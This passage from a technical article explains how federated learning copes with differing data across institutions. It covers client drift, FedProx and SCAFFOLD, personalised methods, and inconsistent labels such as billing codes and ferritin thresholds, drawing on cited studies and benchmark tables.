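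Shorter steps reduce the drift. With a step size of 0.01, training with five local steps settles at 0.88, but it needs many more rounds. Adding rounds without shortening the steps does not help, because the algorithm has already settled, nor does adding records, because the example has no random error. There would be no drift if the hospitals had the same best value. In this simple case, there would also be none if their losses curved equally, since the midpoint would then be the pooled optimum.

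Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, traced the same effect to label shift. ("Non-IID" is the usual term for records that are not independent draws from one distribution.) They bounded the gap between the FedAvg parameters and the pooled ones after each round by the sum of two terms. One is the gap left over from the previous round, which local training can amplify. The other is new, and grows with the distance

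Σ |p_k(c) − p(c)|, summing over the classes c,

where p_k(c) is the share of class c at institution k and p(c) its share overall. If all participants start from the same parameters as pooled training, this distance is the root cause of the divergence.

### Two ways to correct the drift

FedProx adds a penalty of (μ/2)(w − wᵗ)² to each hospital's loss, which pulls the local model back towards wᵗ, the shared model at the start of the round. If both hospitals in the example train until their penalised losses are as small as possible, the shared model settles at 0.64 for μ = 1, 0.84 for μ = 10 and 0.89 for μ = 100. But a stronger penalty slows training. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to the settling value for μ = 1, 28% for μ = 10 and only 5% for μ = 100. FedProx therefore reduces drift without eliminating it, and whoever runs the training has to choose a μ that balances drift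 against speed.

SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step. Hospital k keeps an estimate c_k of its own gradient, the server keeps the average c of these estimates, and a local step becomes

w ← w − η(∇F_k(w) − c_k + c),

where η is the step size. At w = 0.90, the gradient is 0.9 at hospital A and −0.9 at hospital B, and their average is 0. Each hospital subtracts its own gradient and adds 0, so neither moves, and the pooled optimum is now a resting point however many local steps they take.

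However, SCAFFOLD may not reach that point. If the estimates are exact at the start of every round, the example converges with 11 or fewer local steps, but with 12 or more it overshoots further each round. SCAFFOLD also doubles the size of the messages, and its estimates go stale when a participant misses rounds.

Even a perfect correction would only bring the hospitals to 0.90, where hospital A's loss is 0.41. Its own model would have a loss of 0. Both methods still produce one model for everyone, so neither gives hospital A in the prevalence example its 17%.

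### Early experiments with skewed labels

The first experiments exaggerated label shift to measure how much it could reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used three datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits, spoken keywords, and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They divided each dataset equally among ten participants. When every participant had a random mix of classes, FedAvg nearly matched pooled training. The other splits reduced accuracy by the following percentage points, depending on the training settings.

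| | Digits | Photographs | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes per participant | 2 | 15–16 | 12–15 |
| One class per participant | 7–11 | 37–51 | 44–55 |

They then varied the distance between each participant's mix of classes and the overall mix, from 0 to 1.8, the distance when each participant has only one class. Accuracy on the photographs was 81% at a distance of 0 and 78% at 1.08, then fell to 74% at 1.44, 54% at 1.76 and 44% at 1.8. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred when participants had hardly any classes in common.

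Because accuracy fell so steeply at extreme distances, reducing such a distance even slightly should help a great deal. Giving every participant the same set of records, drawn from all classes and equal to 5% of the data, raised accuracy on the photographs by about 30 points. Hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records could do this only if suitable public data existed.

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of difference between participants' data in one benchmark with nine datasets. There were usually ten participants, who trained for 50 rounds and made ten passes over their own records in each round. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, and most come from *NIID-Bench*, the benchmark's public code and results page.

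| Split among ten participants | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix, equal counts | 70.4% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Same mix, unequal counts | 72.0% | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Different levels of noise in the images | 68.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Random, moderately uneven class shares | 68.2% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Two classes each | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.1% |

Unequal record counts did not harm FedAvg, because it already weights the models by record count. In the version of SCAFFOLD that Li and colleagues tested, the server weights the models by record count but gives every participant's correction equal weight. The corrections no longer cancel when the counts differ, which may explain part of SCAFFOLD's drop in accuracy. FedNova, a fourth method designed for participants that take different numbers of local steps, fell to 10.0% accuracy with unequal counts, the level expected from guessing.

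The specialised methods helped little with label shift. When each participant had two classes, FedProx beat FedAvg by 0.9 points, a small fraction of the 20 points lost. All the methods also performed poorly under label shift on the three tabular datasets, which matters for hospitals with records like the heart-disease ones. When only ten of 100 participants trained in each round, SCAFFOLD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.0%, even with the same mix of classes everywhere. Hospitals that take part in every round should not have this problem.

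### Results from 2026

Newer networks still perform badly when each institution holds only one class. In *FederatedFactory*, Moleri, Internò and colleagues (2026) tested a larger network on CIFAR-10, where pooled training reached 94.7% accuracy. FedAvg reached 89.8% when class shares were strongly uneven, but only 11.4% when each institution had one class. In the one-class setting, FedProx reached 18.1% and SCAFFOLD 13.0%. On a dataset of skin lesions, FedAvg predicted the most common class for every lesion.

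An institution whose patients are all ill can minimise its loss by predicting illness for everyone, so its local training steps do not help the classifier tell ill patients from well ones. Averaging full gradients after every step still matches pooled training, whatever classes the institutions hold. One exception is a network with batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values using the other records in the same batch and so behaves differently when a batch has only one class. Otherwise, the damage comes from the local steps taken between averages to reduce communication. Moleri and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that training a shared classifier's parameters "fails unconditionally" in this setting.

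One solution is to exchange image generators instead of classifiers. Each institution trains a generator on the one class it holds and sends it out once. The recipients use the generators to produce artificial images of every class, then train an ordinary classifier on them. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 84.3% when a server trained the final classifier, and to 90.6% when the institutions trained their own and combined the predictions. But on a set of tissue images, the better version reached only 67.9%, against 84.8% for pooled training. The method also needed roughly 40 times as much computing as FedAvg on CIFAR-10, and there is no formal guarantee that a generator will not reproduce images of real patients.

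The harm was much smaller at the two blood-cell centres. Ansah and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Network | JHH alone | MUH alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0% | 41.1% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| DINOv2-Small | 51.5% | 46.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

Training together therefore helped, but the federated models still scored 4 and 9 points below the pooled ones. The centres differed in both cell mix and staining, and they averaged their models only five times, so the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed to the gap.

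The federated results in the table come from taking the median of each parameter instead of a weighted average. With the DINOv2 network, the median version failed to identify any of the 12 metamyelocytes, a rare immature cell type, in the test set. Ansah and colleagues attribute this to the median suppressing weak signals from rare classes. But the median of two numbers is their midpoint, so with two centres the method is an equally weighted average. A more likely cause is that the centres had only 61 and 9 images of these cells.

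Unequal volumes can even help when the records have no labels. *Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified diatoms, a kind of microscopic algae, with four simulated sites. The sites first trained a shared network to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled images, then trained it to classify 36 types, using 50 labelled images per type at each site. When each site had about 18,000 unlabelled images, the final accuracy was 84.9%. When one site had 39,000 and two had about 7,000 each, it rose to 86.3%, close to the 87.1% from pooled training.

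Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to FedAvg giving the most weight to the largest site, which had learned from the most varied images. The sites received random images, so they differed only in how many they had. The gain was also inconsistent, since milder imbalances gave 84.3% and 84.7%, slightly below the equal split. The result is therefore not evidence that a dominant hospital with unusual patients would improve a shared model.

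Differences in the labelled classes reduced accuracy more. Accuracy fell by 15 to 16 points when each type was present at an average of 1.5 of the four sites instead of 3.5. However, each site holding a type had 50 labelled images of it, so this change also cut the average number of labelled images per type from 175 to 75. Some of the loss would probably have occurred in pooled training too.

### A different model for each institution

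*A Survey on Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Gao, Yao and Yang, 2022) describes personalised methods as replacing the single model's parameter vector w, which has to keep the sum of all the institutions' losses low, with a separate w_k for each institution. This change alone would amount to local training, because each institution's loss would depend only on its own parameters. A personalised method must therefore also link the models, and the link determines how the update changes.

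Institutions can share most of the model's parameters and keep a few local. Each heart-disease hospital would share updates to the 13 weights but keep its own constant. This handles label shift exactly if logistic regression describes the patients correctly, because prevalence then affects only the constant. It does not help if the effect of age or cholesterol differs between hospitals.

A penalty like the one in FedProx can also link the hospitals' models by keeping each one close to a shared model. Unlike in FedProx, each hospital keeps its own model at the end. A weak penalty leaves small hospitals with imprecise models, while a strong one brings back the compromise that personalisation was meant to avoid.

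A third approach sorts the institutions into clusters and averages updates only within each cluster. In *Clust-PSI-PFL* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues, 2025), each institution sends the server its count of each label. The server scores how much each institution's label proportions differ from the overall proportions, clusters institutions with similar scores and trains one model per cluster. Across six datasets, this improved accuracy by up to 18% over earlier methods.

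Clustering is less useful when there are few institutions. The procedure considers every number of clusters from two to one fewer than the number of participants, so four hospitals would form two or three clusters. With three clusters, two of the hospitals would each be alone and gain nothing from the others. The method also addresses only label shift, and it reveals every hospital's label counts to the server unless the hospitals add further protection.

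In *FLUX*, Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) group institutions by a short numerical summary of their inputs and labels, and report average gains of up to 23 points over the best earlier methods. Most personalised methods need labelled records from every institution that will use them, but *FLUX* can assign a new institution without labels to a cluster by its inputs alone. This can work if the new institution's images have a familiar stain, but it cannot distinguish two clusters that have the same inputs and label them differently.

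### One shared model or none

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked out how much any personalised method could gain. Let w_k* be the ideal parameters for institution k, the ones it would find with unlimited records, and let w̄ be their average weighted by record count. The theorem measures how different the K institutions are by

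R² = Σ (n_k/N) ‖w_k* − w̄‖².

Chen and colleagues compare how much worse each method's predictions are than those of the ideal local model. For FedAvg, this excess loss is at most of order 1/N + R². The first term is random error, which is small because all N records contribute to one model, and the second is the error from using one compromise model for all the institutions. For local training, the excess loss is of order K/N because each institution learns from only about N/K records, and it does not depend on how different the institutions are.

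FedAvg therefore has the better guarantee when R² is well below K/N, and local training does when R² is well above it. In the worst case, no other method improves on the better of the two by more than a constant factor. An institution could train both models, test them on records it has set aside, and keep the one with fewer errors.

The threshold K/N is one divided by the average number of records per institution. Large hospitals therefore have less reason to share a model, since the error from even small differences between them outweighs the random error that sharing removes. In the drift example, the ideal values are 0 and 1, so R² is ¼. Ignoring constants, local training would be more accurate once each hospital had more than four records.

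The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which excludes most neural networks, and institutions of similar size, which excludes the heart-disease hospitals. A hospital with 46 records also has few to spare for testing two models. The most important limitation is that the theorem ignores constant factors, which can be large. If hospitals differ only in prevalence, they can share 13 weights and keep only the constant term local, so each hospital has one parameter to learn alone instead of 14. The theorem treats that saving as a constant factor, but it would make a noticeable difference to a small hospital.

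### Do artificial splits resemble real institutions?

Many of these experiments split a single dataset artificially, often with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. For each class, the experimenter draws one share per participant and divides the records accordingly. One parameter controls how uneven the shares are. At high values, all participants get about the same share of each class, while near zero, one participant gets almost all the records in a given class.

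Li and colleagues defend artificial splits by arguing that real federated datasets are hard to obtain and have a fixed number of participants and a fixed degree of difference between them. To learn what label shift does, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping everything else the same.

A Dirichlet split draws the shares of each class independently, but in the blood-cell data JHH has more than MUH of several immature cell types at once: 529 promyelocytes against 42, 138 myelocytes against 25, and 61 metamyelocytes against 9. Medically related cases tend to arrive at the same hospital. A Dirichlet split also keeps each class looking the same at every site, so it doesn't reproduce the differences in staining. Tan and colleagues add that its single parameter changes both how many sites hold a class and how many classes each site holds at once.

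The most extreme splits also appear to exaggerate label shift. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, each blood-cell centre is about 0.39 from the two centres combined, counting only the 11 common cell types. Their photograph classifier lost only 0.1 points at a distance of 0.36, while the blood-cell models lost 4 to 9 points compared with pooled training. This suggests that something other than the cell mix caused much of the gap, although the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

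Even a better measure of label shift could miss important differences between institutions. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025), Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues select their test cases by Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They found that the kind of distance Zhao and colleagues used can give the same value for different degrees of skew, and they prefer their own score. But they also point out that measures of this kind usually compare only class shares and miss differences within a class. Two hospitals with identical proportions of every cell type would be at distance zero on such measures, even if they stained their slides very differently.

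## What happens when each institution makes its own labels?

The methods in the previous section change how institutions combine their models, but most take the labels as given. Each institution produces labels by its own procedure and for its own purposes, so two columns with the same name, such as "iron deficiency" or "fraud", can record different things.

### Where labels come from

A laboratory label records whether a measurement crosses a threshold. It is not fully objective, because each institution decides whom to test, how often, and which threshold to use.

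Billing codes reflect the patient's condition less directly. The practical guide *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders usually enter diagnoses for reimbursement after the patient has gone home, and may record too little or too much. In Switzerland, according to *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach*, hospitals code only the diagnoses that used hospital resources, so a chronic disease that needed no attention during the stay may be missing.

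Fraud labels depend on investigations. A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent because a customer complained or because someone investigated a payment that the bank's software flagged. Payments that nobody investigated enter the data as legitimate, so a bank that investigates more payments will record more fraud even if its customers experience the same amount of it.

Other labels are a person's judgement, as when a radiologist reads an X-ray. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, studied chest X-ray classifiers on several datasets. They concluded that the trouble with applying a classifier to another dataset comes from a shift in the labels rather than the images.

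*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) measures how much coding differs between two children's hospitals, SickKids in Toronto and Lucile Packard at Stanford. The two hospitals' patients had similar ages and lengths of stay. The table gives the percentage of admissions with each condition, first by laboratory result and then by diagnosis code.

| | Laboratory, Toronto | Laboratory, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
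|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 9.2% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 18.0% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Low neutrophils | 7.2% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Anaemia | 25.0% | 42.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

High potassium was more common in Toronto than at Stanford according to laboratory results, but only 38 of the 59,298 Toronto admissions had a code for it. Even if every code was correct, coders recorded less than 1% of the cases in Toronto and at most 22% at Stanford.

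The laboratory labels were not fully comparable either. Each hospital used its own reference ranges, so the same platelet count in a child could be labelled normal at one and abnormal at the other. When Guo and colleagues applied one common threshold for mildly raised potassium, Toronto's rate went from higher than Stanford's to lower, at 5.7% of admissions compared with 7.5%. Toronto also ran fewer tests per day in hospital, which gave it fewer chances to record an abnormal result.

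### One ferritin threshold at two institutions

In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026) trained a federated classifier to predict low ferritin from a routine blood count. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and a low level in the blood indicates iron deficiency. They ran the classifier across two institutions, Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), a British blood service. Both labelled a record positive if ferritin was below 15 µg/L, the World Health Organization's threshold.

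| | Amsterdam | NHSBT |
|---|---|---|
| Who had a ferritin test | Hospital patients whose doctors ordered one | All donors in a trial |
| Training records | 44,032 | about 31,000 |
| Positive | 2.8% | 19.5% |
| Median ferritin of the negatives | 602 µg/L | 39 µg/L |

Amsterdam's doctors order the test for several reasons, such as monitoring treatment and ruling out iron overload. The NHSBT records come from INTERVAL, a trial of how often people can safely give blood. It tested every participant but excluded people with established anaemia, so many of its positive cases were mild and hard to detect from a blood count.

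The threshold also means something different at each site, because inflammation raises ferritin regardless of how much iron the body has stored. A hospital patient with inflammation might have as little stored iron as a donor labeled positive, but have a ferritin level of 25 µg/L and so be labeled negative. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues expect the threshold to miss cases in Amsterdam for this reason, and note that doctors often use 30 µg/L instead. The difference between the sites is therefore a mix of label shift, differences in patients, and differences in what the label measures.

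Each site first ran its blood counts through DeepCBC, an existing neural network that turns a blood count into 256 numbers. The sites left this network unchanged and trained only a small classifier, with 41,601 parameters, on its output. This made the messages about a thousand times smaller than they would have been if the sites had sent the whole network. Training took up to 50 rounds, and in each round the sites made ten passes over their own records.

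They compared FedAvg and FedProx with FedMAP, a personalised method that Zhang, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *FedMAP*. Like FedProx, FedMAP penalises a site for moving away from the shared model w̄, but each site keeps its own model w_k at the end. The server also weights the models by

(probability of site k's labels under its own model) × (closeness of w_k to w̄)

instead of by record count. Closeness here is the height at w_k of a bell curve centred on w̄. The 2026 project replaced the fixed penalty with one that the system learns during training. In an early test with ten artificial sites, five of which had 85% of their records in one class, FedMAP averaged 80.4% accuracy, against 75.2% for local training and 52.9% for FedAvg. The inputs at those sites also differed, which made the task especially hard for a single model.

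The project's results on held-out patients were as follows.

| | ROC-AUC, Amsterdam | ROC-AUC, NHSBT | Balanced accuracy, Amsterdam | Balanced accuracy, NHSBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.9470 | 0.8558 | 0.8964 | 0.7344 |
| FedAvg | 0.9380 | 0.8432 | 0.8436 | 0.7719 |
| FedProx | 0.9446 | 0.8487 | 0.8539 | 0.7774 |
| FedMAP | 0.9594 | 0.8671 | 0.8899 | 0.7879 |

By ROC-AUC, FedAvg was worse than local training at both sites and FedMAP was better at both, but the differences are small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every comparison with local training except FedMAP's in Amsterdam, where they are clearly separate. A paired test, which compares two models patient by patient, could have detected smaller differences, but Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues did not run one.

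They attribute FedAvg's result to its weights, saying that the shared model favoured Amsterdam's patients because Amsterdam had 1.4 times as many training records. But the weights were fairly even, at 59% and 41%, and this explanation doesn't account for Amsterdam also doing worse. FedMAP may give Amsterdam even more weight, because labels that are 97% negative are easy to predict. A model that predicted the local prevalence for every patient would have an average loss of 0.13 in Amsterdam and 0.49 at NHSBT. FedMAP more likely did better because each site kept its own model. The results can't confirm this, because neither FedAvg with equal weights nor another personalised method was tested.

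In Amsterdam, however, local training had the highest balanced accuracy. Unlike ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff above which a prediction counts as positive. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues suggest that FedMAP ranked Amsterdam's patients better, but that the best cutoff did not shift with the improved ranking.

This is plausible, because at NHSBT FedAvg ranked donors worse than the local model but had a balanced accuracy almost 4 points higher, so the cutoffs evidently mattered a lot. The gap between FedMAP and local training in Amsterdam is also only 0.0065, which is well within the confidence intervals, while FedAvg's loss of 5 points there is well outside them.

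Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues also say that they kept the 15 µg/L threshold at both sites, and they describe the use of 30 µg/L as a crude way to re-optimise it. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because the ferritin threshold determines which patients count as deficient, while the cutoff determines which predictions count as positive. Choosing a better cutoff would not correct the labels of inflamed patients, but it would be an easy way to test the main explanation, because each site could choose its own cutoff on its validation records. Until that is done, there is no evidence that doctors in Amsterdam would make better decisions with the model, even though it ranks patients better.

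### When no single classifier can satisfy both sites

Concept shift means that institutions give the same input different labels. Suppose hospital A diagnoses heart disease when a major vessel has narrowed by at least 50%, and hospital B requires at least 70%. For a patient whose record suggests a narrowing of about 60%, the chance of a positive label might be 90% at A and 20% at B. If both hospitals see the same number of these patients, the shared model with the lowest loss predicts 55%, which is wrong at both.

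Pooling the records or collecting more of them would give the same 55%. The prior correction from the previous section does not help either, because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, but the hospitals here agree about patients with a narrowing of 20% or 90% and disagree only about those in between.

In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, Brännvall (2026) simulated an extreme case in which participants classified the same kinds of images into ten classes, but half numbered the classes one way and half another.

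| | Handwritten digits | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.5% | 40.8% |
| Local training | 98.1% | 66.8% |
| Automatic clustering (IFCA) | 99.0% | 41.1% |
| One model per numbering | 99.2% | 79.5% |
| Brännvall's method | 99.2% | 80.8% |

FedAvg's score on the digits is about what one would expect, because even a classifier that recognizes every digit can match only half of the participants' labels wherever the numberings disagree. Training one model per numbering works well but requires knowing which participants use the same numbering. IFCA is designed to find these groups by having each participant choose whichever of several shared models has the lowest loss on its records. This worked on the digits but not on the photographs.

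Brännvall instead trains one network for everyone and gives it 32 extra inputs that describe the participant. These are the largest eigenvalues from a principal component analysis of the participant's inputs and labels, and they measure how much the data vary along their main directions. With five numberings of the photographs, the network reached 78.8%, compared with 72.8% for one model per numbering and 28.2% for FedAvg.

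However, renumbering the classes only reorders the label columns, which does not change the eigenvalues. The 32 numbers therefore carry no information about which numbering a participant uses, at least for the digits, where the other columns are pixels. The network probably learned to recognise each participant by chance differences between their samples, which works for participants who were present during training but would not help a new one. Brännvall also trained the network on pooled records, so the experiment does not test how the method would behave under federated averaging.

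If the institutions know how their definitions differ, they can sometimes remove the shift before training. The two hospitals could each keep the measured narrowing and apply the same threshold. This is not possible when a label records only a doctor's conclusion. Even a common threshold may not be enough, as the ferritin project shows.

### Errors at different rates

Under concept shift, both labels can be correct by local standards. A labelling error breaks the institution's own standard, as when a coder overlooks a diagnosis. Suppose institution k misses a share α_k of the true cases and wrongly labels a share β_k of the others, regardless of their inputs. If p(x) is the true chance of disease for a patient with inputs x, the chance of a positive label is

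β_k + (1 − α_k − β_k) p(x).

For high potassium, α was at least 99.3% in Toronto and 78% at Stanford. If β was zero, a child with a 90% chance of having high potassium had at most a 0.6% chance of receiving a code for it in Toronto and a 20% chance at Stanford.

This kind of error preserves the order of patients within each hospital but not across hospitals. At those rates, a Stanford child with a 5% chance of high potassium would be more likely to have a code than the Toronto child with a 90% chance. A shared classifier could therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise the hospital. Prior correction would make this worse, because it would adjust the predictions to each hospital's rate of coding instead of its rate of disease.

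An institution that knows its error rates can correct for them. It applies the formula above to the shared model's prediction before comparing it with the recorded label, so that the model itself learns p(x). To estimate the rates, it needs some records with labels it can trust. Guo and colleagues had such records because they chose seven conditions that a laboratory test can settle, but most diagnoses have no such test.

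The formula also fails if errors depend on the inputs. At Stanford, hospital units with more abnormal results also had more codes, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.36, so a classifier trained on Toronto's codes might learn which wards code thoroughly.

Other methods look for suspect records during training. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a record whose loss stays high may have a wrong label. But a rare disease can also produce a high loss, especially if only one hospital treats it. *FedGSCA* (2025), a method for medical federated learning, combines sample selection across the federation with an adjustment for each institution. *FNBench* (2025) provides a benchmark for comparing such methods, and *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World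 Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) provides another to help projects choose between them.

Human annotators differ even when they follow the same instructions. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, connected eight German university hospitals to train models that locate the points on heart scans that surgeons need when they replace an aortic valve. The annotators received a common protocol in text and video, and each marked the same 20 public scans for comparison. On average, a mark was 2.6 mm from the mean position, and some hospitals differed systematically. A large training set averages out random differences but not systematic ones, so the shared model learns a compromise between the hospitals' ways of marking.

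### Label sets that only partly overlap

Institutions may also label different things. One hospital might label its chest X-rays for pneumonia and another for an enlarged heart. Ordinary federated averaging can't use both sets of labels, because the two classifiers have different outputs.

*Collaborative training of medical artificial intelligence models with non-uniform labels* (Tayebi Arasteh, Isfort and colleagues, 2023) divides the network in two. All institutions share and average the lower layers, called the backbone, which turn an image into a list of features. Each institution keeps its own final layer, called the head, which turns the features into that institution's labels. Sharing the backbone should help if the labels are related. For example, someone with an enlarged heart is more likely to have lung congestion, so features that reveal one may help detect the other.

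The experiments used five collections of chest X-rays from the US, Asia and Europe and simulated the federation within one network. In the first experiment, joint training used a Vietnamese dataset with labels for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs, and 122,294 German images with two other labels. The gain over local training shrank as the Vietnamese dataset grew.

| Vietnamese training images | ROC-AUC, local | ROC-AUC, shared backbone |
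|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 15,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Training on all five collections together, with five labels each, raised the ROC-AUC by 0.018 for the Vietnamese dataset, the smallest, and by 0.014 for one of the American datasets. The other three gained 0.002 or less. An institution with few labels therefore has the most reason to join.

Separate heads also avoid concept shift, since two hospitals that define pneumonia differently can each keep their own definition, but nobody gets a classifier for all the labels. *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets* (Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson, 2025) describes how to build one when participants also keep their lists of labels secret from each other. Its example is a group of drug companies that want to predict adverse reactions together, but whose lists of compounds would reveal their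 research plans.

In their version of FedAvg, the server sends each participant the backbone and only those rows of the final layer that belong to its own labels. The server then averages each row over the participants that hold that label, weighted by record count. The justification comes from the formula that such networks use to turn scores into probabilities. If s_y is the score of label y, then among the labels in participant k's set Y_k,

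P(y | x, y in Y_k) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_z), summing over the labels z in Y_k.

A hospital's classifier uses the same scores as the full classifier, but the sum in its denominator has fewer terms. If the full classifier gives three diseases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a hospital that labels only the first two should give them 62.5% and 37.5%. The odds between them are 5 to 3 in both cases, so both classifiers can use the same parameters.

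This requires that a participant's data contain no records from classes it has no label for, but medical data often does. A hospital with no label for the third disease still sees patients who have it, and may record them as healthy or as having one of the other two diseases. The odds then change, and the hospital's rows no longer match the others.

Breitholtz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing. Every participant had 2,000 records, covering between two and ten of the ten labels. Accuracy fell substantially for all methods as participants had fewer labels. The adapted FedAvg, which keeps the label lists secret, did about as well as ordinary FedAvg with public lists. They also tested an extra step, in which the server adjusts the final layer on several thousand unlabelled images to agree with the participants' predictions. This step improved accuracy on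 CIFAR-10 but not on the clothing pictures, and its results varied more.

The lists are secret from the other participants but not from the server, so none of the drug companies could run the server without seeing the others' lists. If only one company holds a label, the average for that label's row is the company's own parameters, and secure aggregation cannot hide them.

### Institutions with few labels or none

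Labelling takes expert time, so many institutions have far more records than labels. The eight German hospitals had 8,104 heart scans. Annotators had marked the valve and the openings of the coronary arteries on 251 scans from seven of the hospitals. Only 116 scans had marks for the membranous septum, a thin wall near the valve, and only 118 had outlines of calcium deposits. Each of these two kinds of label came from three hospitals.

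Tölle and colleagues first trained one network for each type of label, across the hospitals that had that type. Each hospital then ran these networks on its unlabelled scans and treated the predictions as labels for training one combined network, which had a different design and one head for each label type. Finally, the hospitals adjusted the heads using the human labels.

The benefit was uneven. On hospitals whose labels were kept out of training, the combined network's average error for the valve and artery points was 3.54 mm, compared with 3.98 mm for the same design after federated training on the human labels alone. The error for the septum barely changed, from 3.30 mm to 3.29 mm, and the overlap with the human outlines for calcium fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Predicted labels also repeat the systematic errors of the networks that made them.

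A harder case is an institution that joins after the others have finished, and whose records have no labels and include some classes the model was not trained on. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (Eslaminia, Nahrstedt and Shao, 2026) proposes the following procedure.

1. Before they leave, the original sites train a small network for each known class that learns to reconstruct records of that class.
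2. The new site runs its records through all of these networks. If none can reconstruct a record well, the site flags it as unfamiliar.
3. The site groups similar flagged records and adds one output to the classifier for each group.
4. It retrains the classifier on the new groups, together with some reminder of the old classes. The reminder can be an average for each class that the original sites left behind, or a few of the new site's own records that the old model recognised.

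The test used 270 records from industrial welding. Three sites had records of six conditions, and a fourth joined with 36 records of those conditions and 72 records of three new ones. The screening step flagged 97.5% of the unfamiliar records, but also a quarter of the familiar ones. Retraining without a reminder of the old conditions reduced accuracy on them from 93% to 15%. With averages from the original sites as the reminder, accuracy was 87% on the old conditions and 88% on the new ones. With the new site's own records, it was 87% and 90%.

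The two kinds of reminder appear equally good, so the sites can choose according to what they are willing to disclose. But the test set had only 54 records, and all the data came from one machine, with each condition equally common. At a hospital with a different blood analyser, ordinary patients might look unfamiliar. The new groups also have no names until an expert examines them. A hospital without labels cannot discover that its doctors define a known disease differently, so it adopts the original sites' definition without noticing.

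### Why nobody can inspect the suspect labels

If the records were in one place, an analyst who suspected a labelling problem could inspect some of them. In a federation, each institution can examine only its own labels, and its staff are used to the local labelling habits. Testing the model locally does not help much, because the test labels come from the same coders or doctors as the training labels.

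The German hospitals partly solved this problem. They could not exchange scans, so they exchanged the positions of the marked points relative to each other. When Tölle and colleagues plotted these together, they saw that someone had swapped the upper and lower points of the septum. The check works because hearts have similar shapes. With yes-or-no diagnoses, institutions can compare only the rates, and a low rate may be accurate. Without the laboratory results, one could have taken Toronto's 0.1% to mean that few children there had high potassium.

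Having every institution label the same public cases, as the German annotators did, can be used more widely. But it measures how people label when they know others will compare the results, which may differ from how their colleagues labelled patients years earlier.

The server might also notice an odd update, which is one of the few signs of a labelling error. In the first section's example, the four heart-disease hospitals returned 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 for one parameter, and the third value stands out. Secure aggregation protects patients by showing the server only totals, from which it computes the average of 0.31, so the server can't see that one hospital's value is unusual.

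It also protects anyone who falsifies labels on purpose, which is known as label poisoning. A bank could mark one type of fraud as legitimate before training, so that its competitors' detectors learn to let that fraud through. If the bank then followed the protocol exactly, its update would be a correct computation on false labels, with values in the normal range, so the cryptographic range proofs described earlier would not catch it. Tölle and colleagues assume that their hospitals are honest, on the grounds that they know each other and have a common goal, but this would be harder to assume of competing banks.

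Even a server that can see every update cannot determine why one is unusual. The hospital that returned 0.9 has only 46 patients, so the value may be chance. The hospital might also treat unusual patients, have swapped two label codes, or be cheating. Common defences take the median of the updates or discard those far from the rest, whatever the cause. If the hospital is an honest specialist centre, these defences can discard information from the kinds of records that the other hospitals most lack.

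FedMAP makes a similar trade-off. It gives more weight to models close to the shared one, and Zhang, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues present the reduced influence of outlying sites as an advantage. An unusual hospital keeps its own model, but the others learn less from it. The weights are also a poor defence against cheating, because each site calculates its own weight and could report a false one. The iron-deficiency project kept a signed log of every training action, which would let the partners trace an update to the institution that sent it, but not check that institution's labels.

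## What do the exchanged updates and the finished model reveal?

A gradient computed from one patient's record can contain the entire record, including the diagnosis. Institutions rarely send such a gradient, because an update normally combines many records and often many training steps. How much anyone can recover depends on how the institution computed the update and who sees it. Secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from the server, but the finished model can still reveal information about the people whose records were used to train it.

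### Recovering the labels

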